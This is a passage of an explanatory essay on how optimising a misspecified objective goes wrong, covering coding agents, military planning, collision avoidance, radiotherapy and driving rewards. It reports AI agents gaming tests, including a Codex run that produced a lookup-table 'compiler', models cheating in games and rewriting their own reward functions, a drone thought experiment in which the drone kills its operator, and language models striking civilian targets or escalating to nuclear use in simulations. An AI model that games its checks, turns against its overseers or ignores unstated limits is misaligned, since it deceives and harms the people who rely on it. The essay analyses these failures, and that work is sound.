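Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden scores was smaller, but even the strongest had some gap. Giving the agents more rounds of search did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

One run shows almost exactly the same pattern as the convoy table. The task was to write a C compiler. An outer search program repeatedly prompted the coding agent Codex for new versions and favoured those with the best visible scores.

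| Version | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Real compiler, 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| Lookup table, 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% |

The agent made the second program by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler and storing the answers, so the program itself compiled nothing. A shorter search would have returned a mediocre compiler, but the longer search returned a useless program with a much better score.

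Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent built features separately that then failed to work together, which could mean that the task was too hard. So part of the gap reflects a lack of skill, and it shrinks, as expected, with more skilled agents. Better tests helped only sometimes. Adding visible tests of combined features cut the gap on a database task from 35 to 9 percentage points, but on the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points.

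Two other experiments suggest that greater ability helps but doesn't solve the problem. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models hacked less, but the largest, with 32 billion parameters, still had a hacking rate of 11.9% with clean data and the better of two reward designs. *EvilGenie* (2025), another coding benchmark, found that hacking tended to decrease with ability among Anthropic's reasoning models, whereas OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher rates on ambiguous problems. How a developer trains a model may matter as much as the model's ability.

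The original claim therefore holds for a planner that searches for the best score on a fixed objective. More search brings more risk, as in the convoy table. But a more capable language model also interprets the task better, which reduces the risk. An agent that combines a capable model with a long search is subject to both effects.

### Quantilization: choosing a good plan instead of the best one

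If the danger lies at the very top of the ranking, a planner could avoid choosing plans from there. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out one way to do this, called a quantilizer, for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the method. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ of ordinary plans, such as those human staff would choose, weighted by how often they would choose them. It ranks the plans by the objective, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its weight. With q = 1 it imitates the staff, and as q shrinks it becomes more like a maximiser.

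The method's appeal is a bound on harm that requires no knowledge of what the objective omits. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the unknown harm of plan a, and let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution means scaling up the surviving probabilities by 1/q, so no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives

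E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)c(a) = (1/q) · E_γ[c]

A quantilizer ranks the plans that staff would ordinarily choose by how well they meet the objective, then picks at random from the top fraction q. Its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of an ordinary plan, so picking from the top tenth can do at most ten times the expected harm, and picking from the top hundredth at most a hundred times. A maximiser has no such bound, because it can choose with certainty a plan that the staff would almost never choose.

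Suppose staff officers given the convoy order would choose Route A 90% of the time, Route C 9% and Route B 1%. The harm is the part of the true cost that the objective leaves out: 0 for Route A, 100 for Route C and 200 for Route B.

| Planner | Expected minutes | Expected harm | Expected true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates staff (q = 1) | 59.0 | 11 | 70.0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 57.9 | 22 | 79.9 |
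| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 49.5 | 110 | 159.5 |
| Maximiser | 45.0 | 200 | 245.0 |

Both quantilizers reach the bound exactly (11/0.5 = 22 and 11/0.1 = 110), and both do worse than imitation because every faster route is also harmful. The bound limits the damage but does not guarantee any benefit.

The method works well when harmful plans are rare among the high-scoring ones. Suppose the ambulances have plenty of fuel, so Route C is harmless. The staff choose Route A 60% of the time, Route C 39% and Route B 1%. A quantilizer with q = 0.4 then picks Route C 97.5% of the time and Route B 2.5%. Its expected true cost is 54.9, against 58.0 for the staff and 245 for the maximiser. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

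Taylor also proved that the method is optimal in a specific sense. The post *explained simply quantilizers* says that a designer cannot do better than quantilize if all they know about the true harm is that the base distribution has a limited amount of it on average. It also notes that ordinary language model training already includes a related restraint, a penalty for moving too far from a base model.

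Quantilizing has considerable drawbacks. Somebody must supply a base distribution that is safe on average, and for a new kind of operation there may be no record of what sensible staff would do. Multiplying even a small chance of disaster by 100 may be unacceptable. Lowering q raises both the score and the risk, and *Embedded Agency* warns that failure may come suddenly as q falls. A quantilizer also can't find plans far better than anything people would think of, which are often the reason for using a planner. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and the bound on risk can weaken when a planner quantilizes each step separately. With q = 0.1 at each of three steps, some combination of choices could become 1,000 times as likely as before. Quantilizing once over whole plans avoids this, but requires a base distribution over whole plans.

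### Would a capable system know what the commander meant?

One objection to this whole account is that a machine clever enough to outmanoeuvre people would also know that the commander doesn't want ambulances stuck behind trucks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has called the "dumb superintelligence" a myth.

A planner can know the purpose of an instruction without acting on it, just as the convoy planner still picks Route B after being told what that route blocks. The compiler run is an example from a real system. Codex had already written a genuine compiler, so the problem was probably not that it misunderstood the word "compiler". But the outer search chose between versions by their visible score, and the model's understanding did not affect that choice.

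The reply is weaker for a language model agent that reads an order and acts on it, because the model's reading of the order is the objective, or a large part of it. Better understanding therefore directly improves the objective. This fits the smaller gaps that Zhao and colleagues found in stronger models, and the finding in *EvilGenie* that agents hacked far more on ambiguous problems than on clear ones.

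Other results suggest that understanding an instruction isn't enough to make a model follow it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five recent models played text games in which researchers could verify cheating. Instructions to obey the rules reduced the cheating but did not end it, and most models cheated more as the games became harder. Misunderstanding can't easily explain why difficulty mattered so much, though harder games may also leave fewer honest ways to win.

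*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) comes closest to measuring the two things separately. It scores models' written reasoning on coding tasks for whether the model assesses if its solution does the intended job and whether it predicts what the grader will accept. A separate direct probe tests how far the model has learned to anticipate the grader. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.10 on this probe and hacked 8% of the time, while models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 0.60 to 0.65 and hacked 45% to 50% of the time. Yet an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 had the highest probe score, 0.82, and hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models, at 48%. So knowing how to satisfy the grader does not always lead a model to exploit it, which supports the reply. Training can apparently weaken the link between the two, which gives the objectors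 some support. All these models are very small by current standards.

Laboratory experiments of this kind also share a weakness, which is that they don't establish how models would behave outside the laboratory. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game, and some of the models went on to rewrite their own reward function without being trained to do so. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases, but further training against gaming did not eliminate it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) accepts that models can do such things and says the open question is whether they would under natural conditions.

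To decide between the two sides, an experiment would have to record both what the agent believes the person wants and what it does on the same task. In the convoy case, researchers could ask one copy of the agent whether the commander would accept trucks on the evacuation road, and give another copy the original order with the same map. They would repeat this with and without a reward for fast delivery, on ordinary tasks with no planted loophole, and with models of increasing ability. If the agents that choose Route B are mostly those whose copies fail to mention the ambulances, better understanding should fix the problem. If the copies describe the commander's wishes correctly and the agents still choose Route B whenever speed earns a reward, the fault lies in what the agents optimise, and a more capable model could have it too.

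## What has been documented in military planning?

Norbert Wiener's war-game machine was imaginary, and most of the military cases writers have cited since then also come from outside real operations. The table labels each case. Only the last comes from a war, and the role of the objective in that case is disputed.

| Case | Kind of evidence | Did the fault lie in the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that "killed its operator", 2023 | Thought experiment | Yes, by construction |
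| Eurisko's fleets, 1981–82 | Game | Only if the game stands for real warfare |
| AlphaDogfight Trials, 2020 | Simulation | Partly, if the contest stands for real air combat |
| RAND's mission planners, 2020 and 2024 | Simulation | Occasionally; weak planning was the larger problem |
| DASH, 2025 | Exercise | No, a factual error |
| Air-war crises played by language models, 2025 | Simulation | Possibly; the instructions left out the law of war |
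| Nuclear crises played by language models, 2026 | Simulation | Unclear, because nobody stated the ultimate goal |
| US air campaign against Iran, 2026 | Operation | Disputed |

Armed forces are buying software that drafts plans. According to *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (2025), the US government invited proposals in 2024 for automating the development of courses of action. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists eight US defence programmes and contracts from 2024 and 2025 that use, or probably will use, language models for decision support. One of them, Thunderforge, is meant to draft operations plans and orders and to play out courses of action in automated war games.

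### The drone that "killed its operator"

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a conference in London. The Undark magazine article *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence* recounts that he seemed to describe a simulation in which a drone was assigned to destroy missile sites. When its human operator interfered, the drone killed the operator and cut the communications system. Many people, including reporters, believed the story. Hamilton then clarified that nobody had run such a simulation and that he had been describing a thought experiment, though he still called it a "plausible outcome".

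An example with invented numbers shows the logic. Suppose a drone scores one point for each missile site it destroys, there are ten sites, and the operator forbids four of the strikes. The drone scores 6 if it obeys, but it can score 10 by killing the operator first, because the scoring doesn't penalize that.

A real planner could find this plan only if it had an available action that harms the operator, its model of the world included the fact that the operator issues the prohibitions, and its score gave points for forbidden strikes. If only approved strikes earned points, a drone without an operator would score nothing, although it could still gain by misleading the operator into approving more. Hamilton's story illustrates how a badly chosen score can turn a supervisor into an obstacle, but it is not evidence that this has happened or of how often it would.

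### Eurisko and the AlphaDogfight Trials

Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko found plans in a game that no sensible admiral would order. Lenat, an AI researcher, used the program in 1981 to design a fleet for a tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller, in which every player had the same budget for warships. Eurisko's fleet, which consisted largely of many slow, heavily armoured ships, won. The organisers changed the rules for the following year, and Lenat won again. By his account, the second fleet destroyed its own damaged ships because, under the new rules, a crippled ship reduced the mobility of the whole fleet. Lenat also steered the search himself, and he claimed more than half of the credit for the first win.

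Lenat's objective matched his purpose, because he wanted to win the tournament and the program helped him do it. The two would differ only if someone used the game as a guide to real fleets. The rules assigned no value to a crew, so there was no penalty for scuttling a damaged ship. The equivalent for the supply convoy would be pushing a broken-down truck off the road with its driver inside because the truck lowers the average speed.

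The AlphaDogfight Trials were closer to a military use. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited eight teams to build AI pilots for one-on-one combat between simulated F-16s. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest from the organisers' side. The AI pilot from the company Heron Systems won the final by 16 kills to 4. It owed much of its success to aggressive and very accurate forward gun attacks, in which it fired while the two aircraft were flying towards each other.

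Heron's program then fought an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, and won 5–0. It usually shot him down at the merge, when the two aircraft first meet. In the fifth fight Banger survived the early passes by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane of the fight, but he still lost.

Air Force training rules restrict head-on gun attacks because the aircraft may collide. The simulation made these attacks more attractive than they would be in the air, for two reasons. First, the program had perfect information about the state of both aircraft, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic. A fighter with ordinary sensors could not aim so precisely, and better modelling of sensors would fix this fault in the simulation. Second, the objective treated a collision as a lost round, whereas in a real collision an air force loses an aircraft and perhaps a pilot. An agent trained on that objective would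 need a new one before it flew a real aircraft.

The organisers knew about this kind of risk. A dogfight gives a learning program a clear score only at the end, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way for behaviour that experts consider good. DeMay and colleagues warn that these rewards tend to encourage behaviour that is unintended or not in the spirit of the game. For their own practice opponents, they relied instead on a series of scenarios that gradually approached the real task.

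### What learned mission planners could not do

Planning a mission means assigning aircraft to targets and routing them past air defences. This is closer to the convoy problem than dogfighting, which lasts minutes and involves a single opponent. Two reports from RAND, a US research institute, describe tests of reinforcement learning on mission planning in simulation.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, trained agents on highly simplified missions against surface-to-air missiles. The agents learned to cooperate, with strike aircraft taking advantage of jammers and decoys. But changes to the reward function could alter their behaviour drastically, often in unexpected ways. The researchers advise designers to take care that the reward captures "risk and intent". They also report problems unrelated to the reward, including inefficient training that sometimes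 collapsed and uncertainty about how much computing a realistic mission with dozens of aircraft and missile sites would require.

Air forces have flown very few real missions against air defences compared with the amount of data that machine learning normally uses, and virtually all of those missions succeeded. A learning planner therefore has to learn about failure in a simulator, where a designer has set the penalty for failing.

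*Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Scholl, Briggs and colleagues, 2024) compared a learned planner with operations research, the older mathematical approach to optimising a well-defined problem, on the task of routing a group of aircraft through enemy airspace. The learned planner typically did worse, but it was faster when the situation changed. An operations research solution applies to a fixed problem, so a new missile site can make it useless. The report recommends learned planners mainly for quick reactions, with operators reviewing the result and using the time gained to work out a better plan by their usual methods.

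This comparison measures how well each method solves the problem as stated, so it can't reveal an omission such as the convoy's evacuation road.

Scholl and colleagues recommend that the Air Force train AI specialists who also understand mission planning, because people without that background may not recognise undesirable behaviour and so can't write a suitable reward.

The US Air Force has also tested machine-generated courses of action with serving officers, in a series of experiments called DASH. In 2025 the software proposed plans within seconds, while human teams needed many minutes. Officers reported that some early machine plans would not have worked, for example because they relied on a sensor unsuited to the weather. Such a plan rests on a factual error, and the software would not propose it if it had the right information about the sensor. The Air Force reported better results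 from a later round.

### Language models choosing targets

Drinkall tested which targets language models choose when their instructions don't mention the law of war. In each simulation, one model played all six nations in a fictional air war that began with a surprise attack. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation could send messages and take up to three actions from a menu of 30. Drinkall ran 90 simulations, 30 with each of three models, and divided them equally among the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

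The instructions made the model the "decision authority" of its nation, responsible for both foreign and military policy. They told it to treat its decisions as if they had real consequences for human lives and infrastructure, and to consider its nation's objectives, which were set out in a short profile. In these profiles, the attacker regards military dominance as the clearest path to regional security, and the country under attack needs to restore deterrence "as fast as possible", the same phrase as in the convoy order. The instructions did not rule out any target or mention legal limits.

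The principle of distinction in international humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilian objects. Drinkall counted a simulation as a breach if any nation struck a purely civilian target at least once. Dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, serve both civilians and the military, and attacks on them may be lawful.

| Model | Simulations with a breach | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
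|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Each simulation allows up to 252 actions (six nations taking three a day for 14 days), so Llama's 3.47 civilian strikes could be as little as 1.4% of what it did. It still committed a breach in two out of three simulations, which matters if a staff uses such a system every day. With only 30 simulations per model, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 34% for Gemini's breach rate and from about 49% to 81% for Llama's. Llama was clearly worse than the other two, but the difference between GPT-4o and Gemini could be due to chance.

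Civilian strikes became more common as the wars went on, occurring in an average of 2.5% of simulations per day over the first four days and 25.3% over the last five. Each nation saw a summary of what the others had done, so one side's attack could provoke the next. A test that examined only the opening plans would have missed most of the breaches.

The menu probably raised the rates. Half of its 30 options were strikes, and Drinkall accepts that this may have encouraged aggression. Five of the strikes were on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. A real targeting staff would not normally list such strikes as options.

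The menu also makes the results harder to explain. It described the refugee camp strike as causing extensive civilian harm, so ignorance of the harm can't explain the choice. It listed no military benefit for that strike, whereas bombing an airbase would ground enemy aircraft, so a planner that sought military advantage and ignored civilians would have had better options. The strikes may have been meant to coerce or retaliate, or the models may have imitated wars described in their training data. The models gave a short reason for each choice, but Drinkall left analyzing those reasons to later research.

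It is therefore uncertain whether the objective was at fault. The instruction was certainly underspecified, since it did not require compliance with the law of war, a limit any officer would take for granted. But Drinkall did not repeat the simulations with that requirement added, which would show how much of the breach rate came from the omission. Drinkall also had no human players for comparison.

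The rates are dated. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 came out in 2024 and Gemini 2.5 in 2025, and their developers have all released newer models. The finding that the models behaved so differently under identical instructions is more durable. When an order leaves a limit unstated, the model's training determines what limit, if any, it applies, so a staff that switches models may change its targeting policy without changing its orders.

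### Nuclear crises without a stated goal

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a higher-stakes scenario. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced a public intention, and chose a private action that could differ from that intention. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at once. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident.

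Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

This behaviour can be called objective misspecification only if there is a purpose to compare it with. Payne assumed that the leaders' ultimate aim would be the security of their state, with power or territory perhaps serving as proxies, but says that the code did not make this explicit. The scenarios did contain pressure to be bold, and Claude justified several escalations by citing the statement that "this opportunity may not come again". Some of the escalation may therefore have come from the briefing.

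GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in scenarios with a fixed deadline than in those without one, which shows how much the verdict on the model depends on the missing goal.

| GPT-5.2 | Without a deadline | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Games in which it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold | 17% | 100% |
| Median of its highest escalation (scale up to 1,000) | 175 | 900 |

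GPT-5.2 failed without a deadline and mostly succeeded with one if its purpose was to win, but those judgements reverse if its purpose was to avoid nuclear war. In a crisis over an alliance, it played against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Payne suggests that training on human raters' preferences had taught the model to avoid escalation, so it was pursuing an objective other than winning, but says that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

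The deadline effect is large, but the experiment can't fully isolate it because each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, such as a threat to the regime's survival. The accident rule also exaggerates the worst outcomes. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the rule moved it up from a lower level that was already nuclear or close to it. Gemini was the only model that chose it deliberately.

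Payne advises testing models under different time pressures, since one that looks restrained without a deadline may become aggressive with one. The same precaution applies to much simpler planners. A convoy system that avoids the evacuation road when told to "deliver the supplies today" may use it when told to deliver them "as fast as possible".

### Strike counts as a stand-in for victory

The United States and Israel began a large air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to US officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, a program that combines intelligence from many sources, to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a pace that Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) attributes partly to AI.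 After a month, the total had reached 13,000.

The United States did not go on to succeed in the war. In June, Turse (2026) judged in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* that President Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. By late November, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a Newsweek analysis, takes its main argument from Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Feldstein says that the military uses targeting systems mainly for operational efficiency, to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He argues that the systems do not address whether more and faster strikes lead to strategic success, but that leaders assumed they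 would and confused speed and scale with victory. According to O'Connor's sources, the US commander in the region was reporting by July that the target list was mostly exhausted, although the war had not been won.

On this account, the number of targets struck was a proxy of the kind described by Goodhart's law. It was easy to count and rose quickly, but it measured the military's output and gave little information about Iran's response.

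Former officials offer a different reading in the same article, saying that the systems largely performed their tasks as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. This defends the software more than the objective, because the convoy planner also performs as programmed when it picks Route B. But it does point to people as the ones who made the decision. Nobody asked Maven to win the war, and it was people who chose to improve speed and then declared victory on the strength of it. In January, the defence secretary had announced an "AI-first" strategy, and in March the regional commander praised AI tools for helping leaders decide faster than the enemy could react.

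Earlier wars support this reading. O'Connor compares the July report to remarks by General Curtis LeMay during the Korean War and by Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld during the war in Afghanistan. In both conflicts, as in Vietnam and Iraq, the United States had overwhelming firepower but often lacked a stable definition of success. Staffs could produce long target lists and mistake them for progress without any AI. A commander who judged the supply operation by the number of convoys dispatched would make the same mistake without an AI planner.

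The two readings are compatible if misspecification is a fault in how people give a task to a system, but they imply different remedies. If the targeting software steered the campaign towards strikes that were easy to find, a better objective for the software should help. But if leaders would have judged the war by the number of strikes anyway, changing the software would achieve little until they changed that measure.

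There may also have been no objective that would have worked. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, treats the war as another failure of strategic air power, with or without AI. If no air campaign could have achieved the stated goals, then no air plan could have met the human requirements, whatever objective was used to select it. The fault would then lie in the decision to fight the war from the air.

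Giving a planner the strategic goal directly would create a different problem. Marcus argues in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations* that generative AI is poorly suited to strategy because it lacks a sound model of the world and copes badly with new situations. A system told to "reopen the strait" would have to predict how Iran's leaders would react to each strike. If its predictions were poor, its plans would be bad even with a correct objective. Counting targets is attractive partly because it doesn't require these predictions.

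The public evidence isn't enough to show which of these explanations is right. It consists mainly of commentary by outside experts and former officials, and the poor outcome of the war, which had many causes. A proper test would need the instructions staff gave the system, its ranking of targets, and an assessment of what each strike achieved. Analysts could then check whether the system ranked targets of little strategic value above better ones, and whether commanders overruled it. The bombing of a girls' school in Minab, the campaign's best-known failure, doesn't help settle the question, because outdated intelligence is among the causes given in media reports.

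Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Without checks, commanders can't tell whether their tools are making things better or worse, and the number of strikes remains the easiest figure to report. Lewis also said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. If so, part of the objective is already missing from the military's software requirements, before an officer gives the software an order.

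## What has been documented in aviation, medicine and driving?

Nobody outside the US military can inspect the objectives behind the targeting in Iran. Civilian engineers more often write their objectives down as a formula or a table of penalties, so outsiders can check what an objective rewards and how its designers revised it.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. TCAS chooses its advice using many hand-written rules. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that one revision with only a few changes took nearly six years. In 2009 the US Federal Aviation Administration began formal research on a successor, ACAS X. Its engineers set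 penalties instead of writing rules, and a computer works out the advice.

Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain the method. A near mid-air collision has a large cost and an alert has a small one. Reversing an earlier instruction or demanding a steeper climb costs extra. The computer starts from the moment of a possible collision and works backwards, calculating the expected cost J of each action a in each state s:

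J(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min J(s′, a′)

Here c is the immediate cost, P is the probability of each next state s′, and the minimum is over the actions a′ available in that state. The results fill a table that the aircraft checks once a second. In an example from the Flight Safety Foundation, levelling off had the lowest cost, 0.1, so ACAS X selected it.

Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 1. If an alert would cut the chance of a near-collision from 1% to 0.1%, the expected penalty would fall from 10 to 2, so the system alerts the pilots. If it would cut the chance from 0.05% to 0.01%, the expected penalty would rise from 0.5 to 1.1, so the system stays silent.

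The designers first optimised ACAS X for safety and few alerts, and that version beat TCAS on both. But it reversed its own instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. It also issued instructions to cross the other aircraft's altitude 54% more often. Pilots find reversals confusing and are reluctant to fly towards a threat, so a plan full of such instructions is likely to fail in a real cockpit.

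The team found these faults by replaying more than 100,000 real encounters, recorded in 21 busy areas around airports, through both systems. They also examined hundreds of encounters individually. They accepted a reversal only if the other aircraft had manoeuvred into danger after the first alert, because otherwise ACAS X should have given better advice at the start. When they found a bad pattern, they described it in general terms and had a computer search the rest of the data for it.

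| Unwanted behaviour | Change to the costs | Ninth version compared with TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated reversals | Higher cost for a reversal, infinite cost for any further one | About two-thirds fewer reversals |
| Disruptive climbs and descents | Higher cost for all alerts, and a new cost that grows with the change in vertical speed | 28% fewer |
| Altitude crossings | Costs tuned to favour crossings only in suitable encounters | 53% fewer |

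Holland and colleagues report that the nine versions took fifteen months and that the last had a 59% lower collision risk than TCAS. The team could not simply ban reversals, because a reversal is sometimes needed to prevent a collision. In 2002 two airliners collided over Überlingen in Germany after one pilot followed an air traffic controller instead of TCAS, and the TCAS logic did not allow the necessary reversal.

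Other unwanted alerts arose because the designers had not included approaches to parallel runways in the model of air traffic. In 2012, ACAS X issued 38% more advisories than TCAS on these approaches. A higher penalty for alerting would have suppressed these alerts, but also useful ones elsewhere. The team instead made a separate table for parallel runways, which applies only to an aircraft the user selects.

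The developers produced these results themselves, partly on the same recorded encounters they had used for tuning. EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation, ran a better test. Its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) simulated a later version in European traffic and looked for measures on which that version did worse than TCAS. The new system cut advisories by about 60%. Its safety benefit was 16% to 24% greater when pilots followed its advice, and about 47% greater when one pilot did not.

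It did worse in a few respects. For example, it issued an advisory in 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS. All the encounters it missed involved aircraft converging very slowly, and the safety simulations showed no resulting harm. EUROCONTROL judged the system acceptable but recommended monitoring it in service, partly because future traffic could contain risks missing from the recorded data.

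### Radiotherapy planning

The purpose of radiotherapy is to destroy a tumour while sparing the healthy tissue around it. Clinicians outline the target and the organs at risk, and software searches for beam settings that give each the right dose, measured in grays (Gy). For a tumour near the spinal cord, a simple objective to minimise might be

F = 100 · mean over target of (d − 60)² + 50 · mean over cord of max(0, d − 45)²

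where d is the dose at each point. The first term penalises any departure from 60 Gy in the target. The second penalises only doses above 45 Gy in the cord. The weights, 100 and 50, express how much each matters. In this invented example, the software compares two plans:

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dose throughout the target | 59 Gy | 60 Gy |
| Highest dose to the cord | 44 Gy | 40 Gy |
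| Other tissue near the target | At most 50 Gy | 70 Gy in a tenth of it, at most 50 Gy in the rest |
| F | 100 | 0 |
| F with a helper structure | 100 | 800 |

Plan 2 has a perfect score, but a clinician would reject it because it gives healthy tissue a higher dose than the tumour. The objective omits that tissue, much as the convoy's objective omits the evacuation road.

To fix this, medical physicists draw a helper structure, a region used only by the software and often shaped like a ring around the target. Here, adding 20 · mean over ring of max(0, d − 50)² to F raises Plan 2's score to 20 × 0.1 × 400 = 800, and the software switches to Plan 1. Helper structures are also useful where the target overlaps an organ. The two terms require incompatible doses at the same points, and a separate structure lets the physicist choose a compromise. A helper structure only covers places that somebody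 thought to draw, so a new hot spot can appear just outside the ring.

This is routine practice rather than a record of accidents. The review *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026) describes planning as repeatedly adjusting objectives and priorities in response to the software's results, particularly dose-volume histograms. These show how much of a structure receives at least a given dose, but not where in the structure the dose falls. Someone who checks only the histograms for the target and the cord would prefer Plan 2.

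Language models can now make some of these adjustments. In one experiment covered by the review, researchers gave models a description of how physicists reason, along with five example cases. The models then changed the optimisation settings from round to round based on histogram figures. Qwen-2.5-Max averaged 16.3 minutes per cervical cancer plan, and LLaMA-3.2 averaged 9.8. The evidence is preliminary, according to the review, and a short planning time is not evidence that a model would notice a fault that doesn't appear in its figures.

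*Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning* (2025) describes a revision in more detail. A language model agent tightened the dose limit for a patient's jawbone to 58 Gy, but the dose levelled off at around 70 Gy while the objective's penalty rose sharply. The agent then relaxed the limit, reasoning that going further might leave the tumour underdosed. Planning took less than five minutes, and the result resembled the comparison plan.

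A human physicist might well have done the same. But the agent changed the objective as well as searching for a better plan, so it decided how much risk to the jaw was acceptable to treat the tumour. A clinician who approves the plan is therefore approving that trade-off as well as checking the calculations.

Another approach is dose mimicking, in which software tries to reproduce a reference dose distribution instead of meeting separate limits set by hand. *RadOncGym* (2026) is a framework for agents that do this. A reference that covers the whole body can protect tissue that nobody listed, but any mistake in the reference becomes part of the objective.

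### Rewards for automated driving

Many researchers who train automated cars by reinforcement learning publish their reward functions. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers from respected conferences and journals and studied ten of them in detail. They devised eight checks for faults in a reward function:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
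| Does the reward pay for a style of driving instead of for results? | Yes in 13 of 19 papers |
| Does it prefer a certain crash to staying parked? | Yes in 7 of the 9 papers where this could be calculated |
| Does it accept more crashes than people would? | Yes in all 9 |
| Do trained cars exploit a loophole? | No catastrophic cases, one milder case |
| Does it omit an outcome that matters? | Examples only |
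| Does it count an outcome twice? | Examples only |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes in all 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Does the paper leave out part of the task's specification? | Yes in 9 of 10 |

Failing one of the first four checks reveals a fault, while failing any other is only a warning. The milder loophole came from a racing game whose reward favoured the middle of the track, so the car stayed there even when another line would have been faster.

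The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how the second check works:

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

The symbols stand for changes in distance covered along the route (d, in metres), speed (v, in km/h), collision damage (c, from 0 to 1), and the share of the car that is on the pavement (s) or in the wrong lane (o). Knox and colleagues calculated the total for three versions of a 1 km trip:

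| Trip | Calculation | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely | 1,000 + 3 | 1,003 |
| Crashes halfway | 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 | 501 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 |

The penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. A car trained on this reward would still have an incentive to arrive safely, because that earns twice as much as crashing halfway. The fault matters when a safe arrival is uncertain. In fog so thick that nine trips in ten would end in a crash halfway, driving still has an expected reward of about 551, so the car would set off when a sensible driver would stay at home.

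The third check measures how much risk a reward accepts. Another of the papers concerned crossing an intersection with a blocked view. Its reward was +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. By Knox and colleagues' estimates, a successful crossing earns 0.8, a crash −10.1 and waiting until time runs out −1. If p is the chance of success at which driving and waiting are equally good, then

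−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), so p ≈ 0.83

The reward therefore favours driving as long as there are more than about five successful crossings for every crash. 

A car could crash about once per kilometre and still score acceptably under the strictest of the nine reward functions. That is roughly 2,000 times the estimated crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

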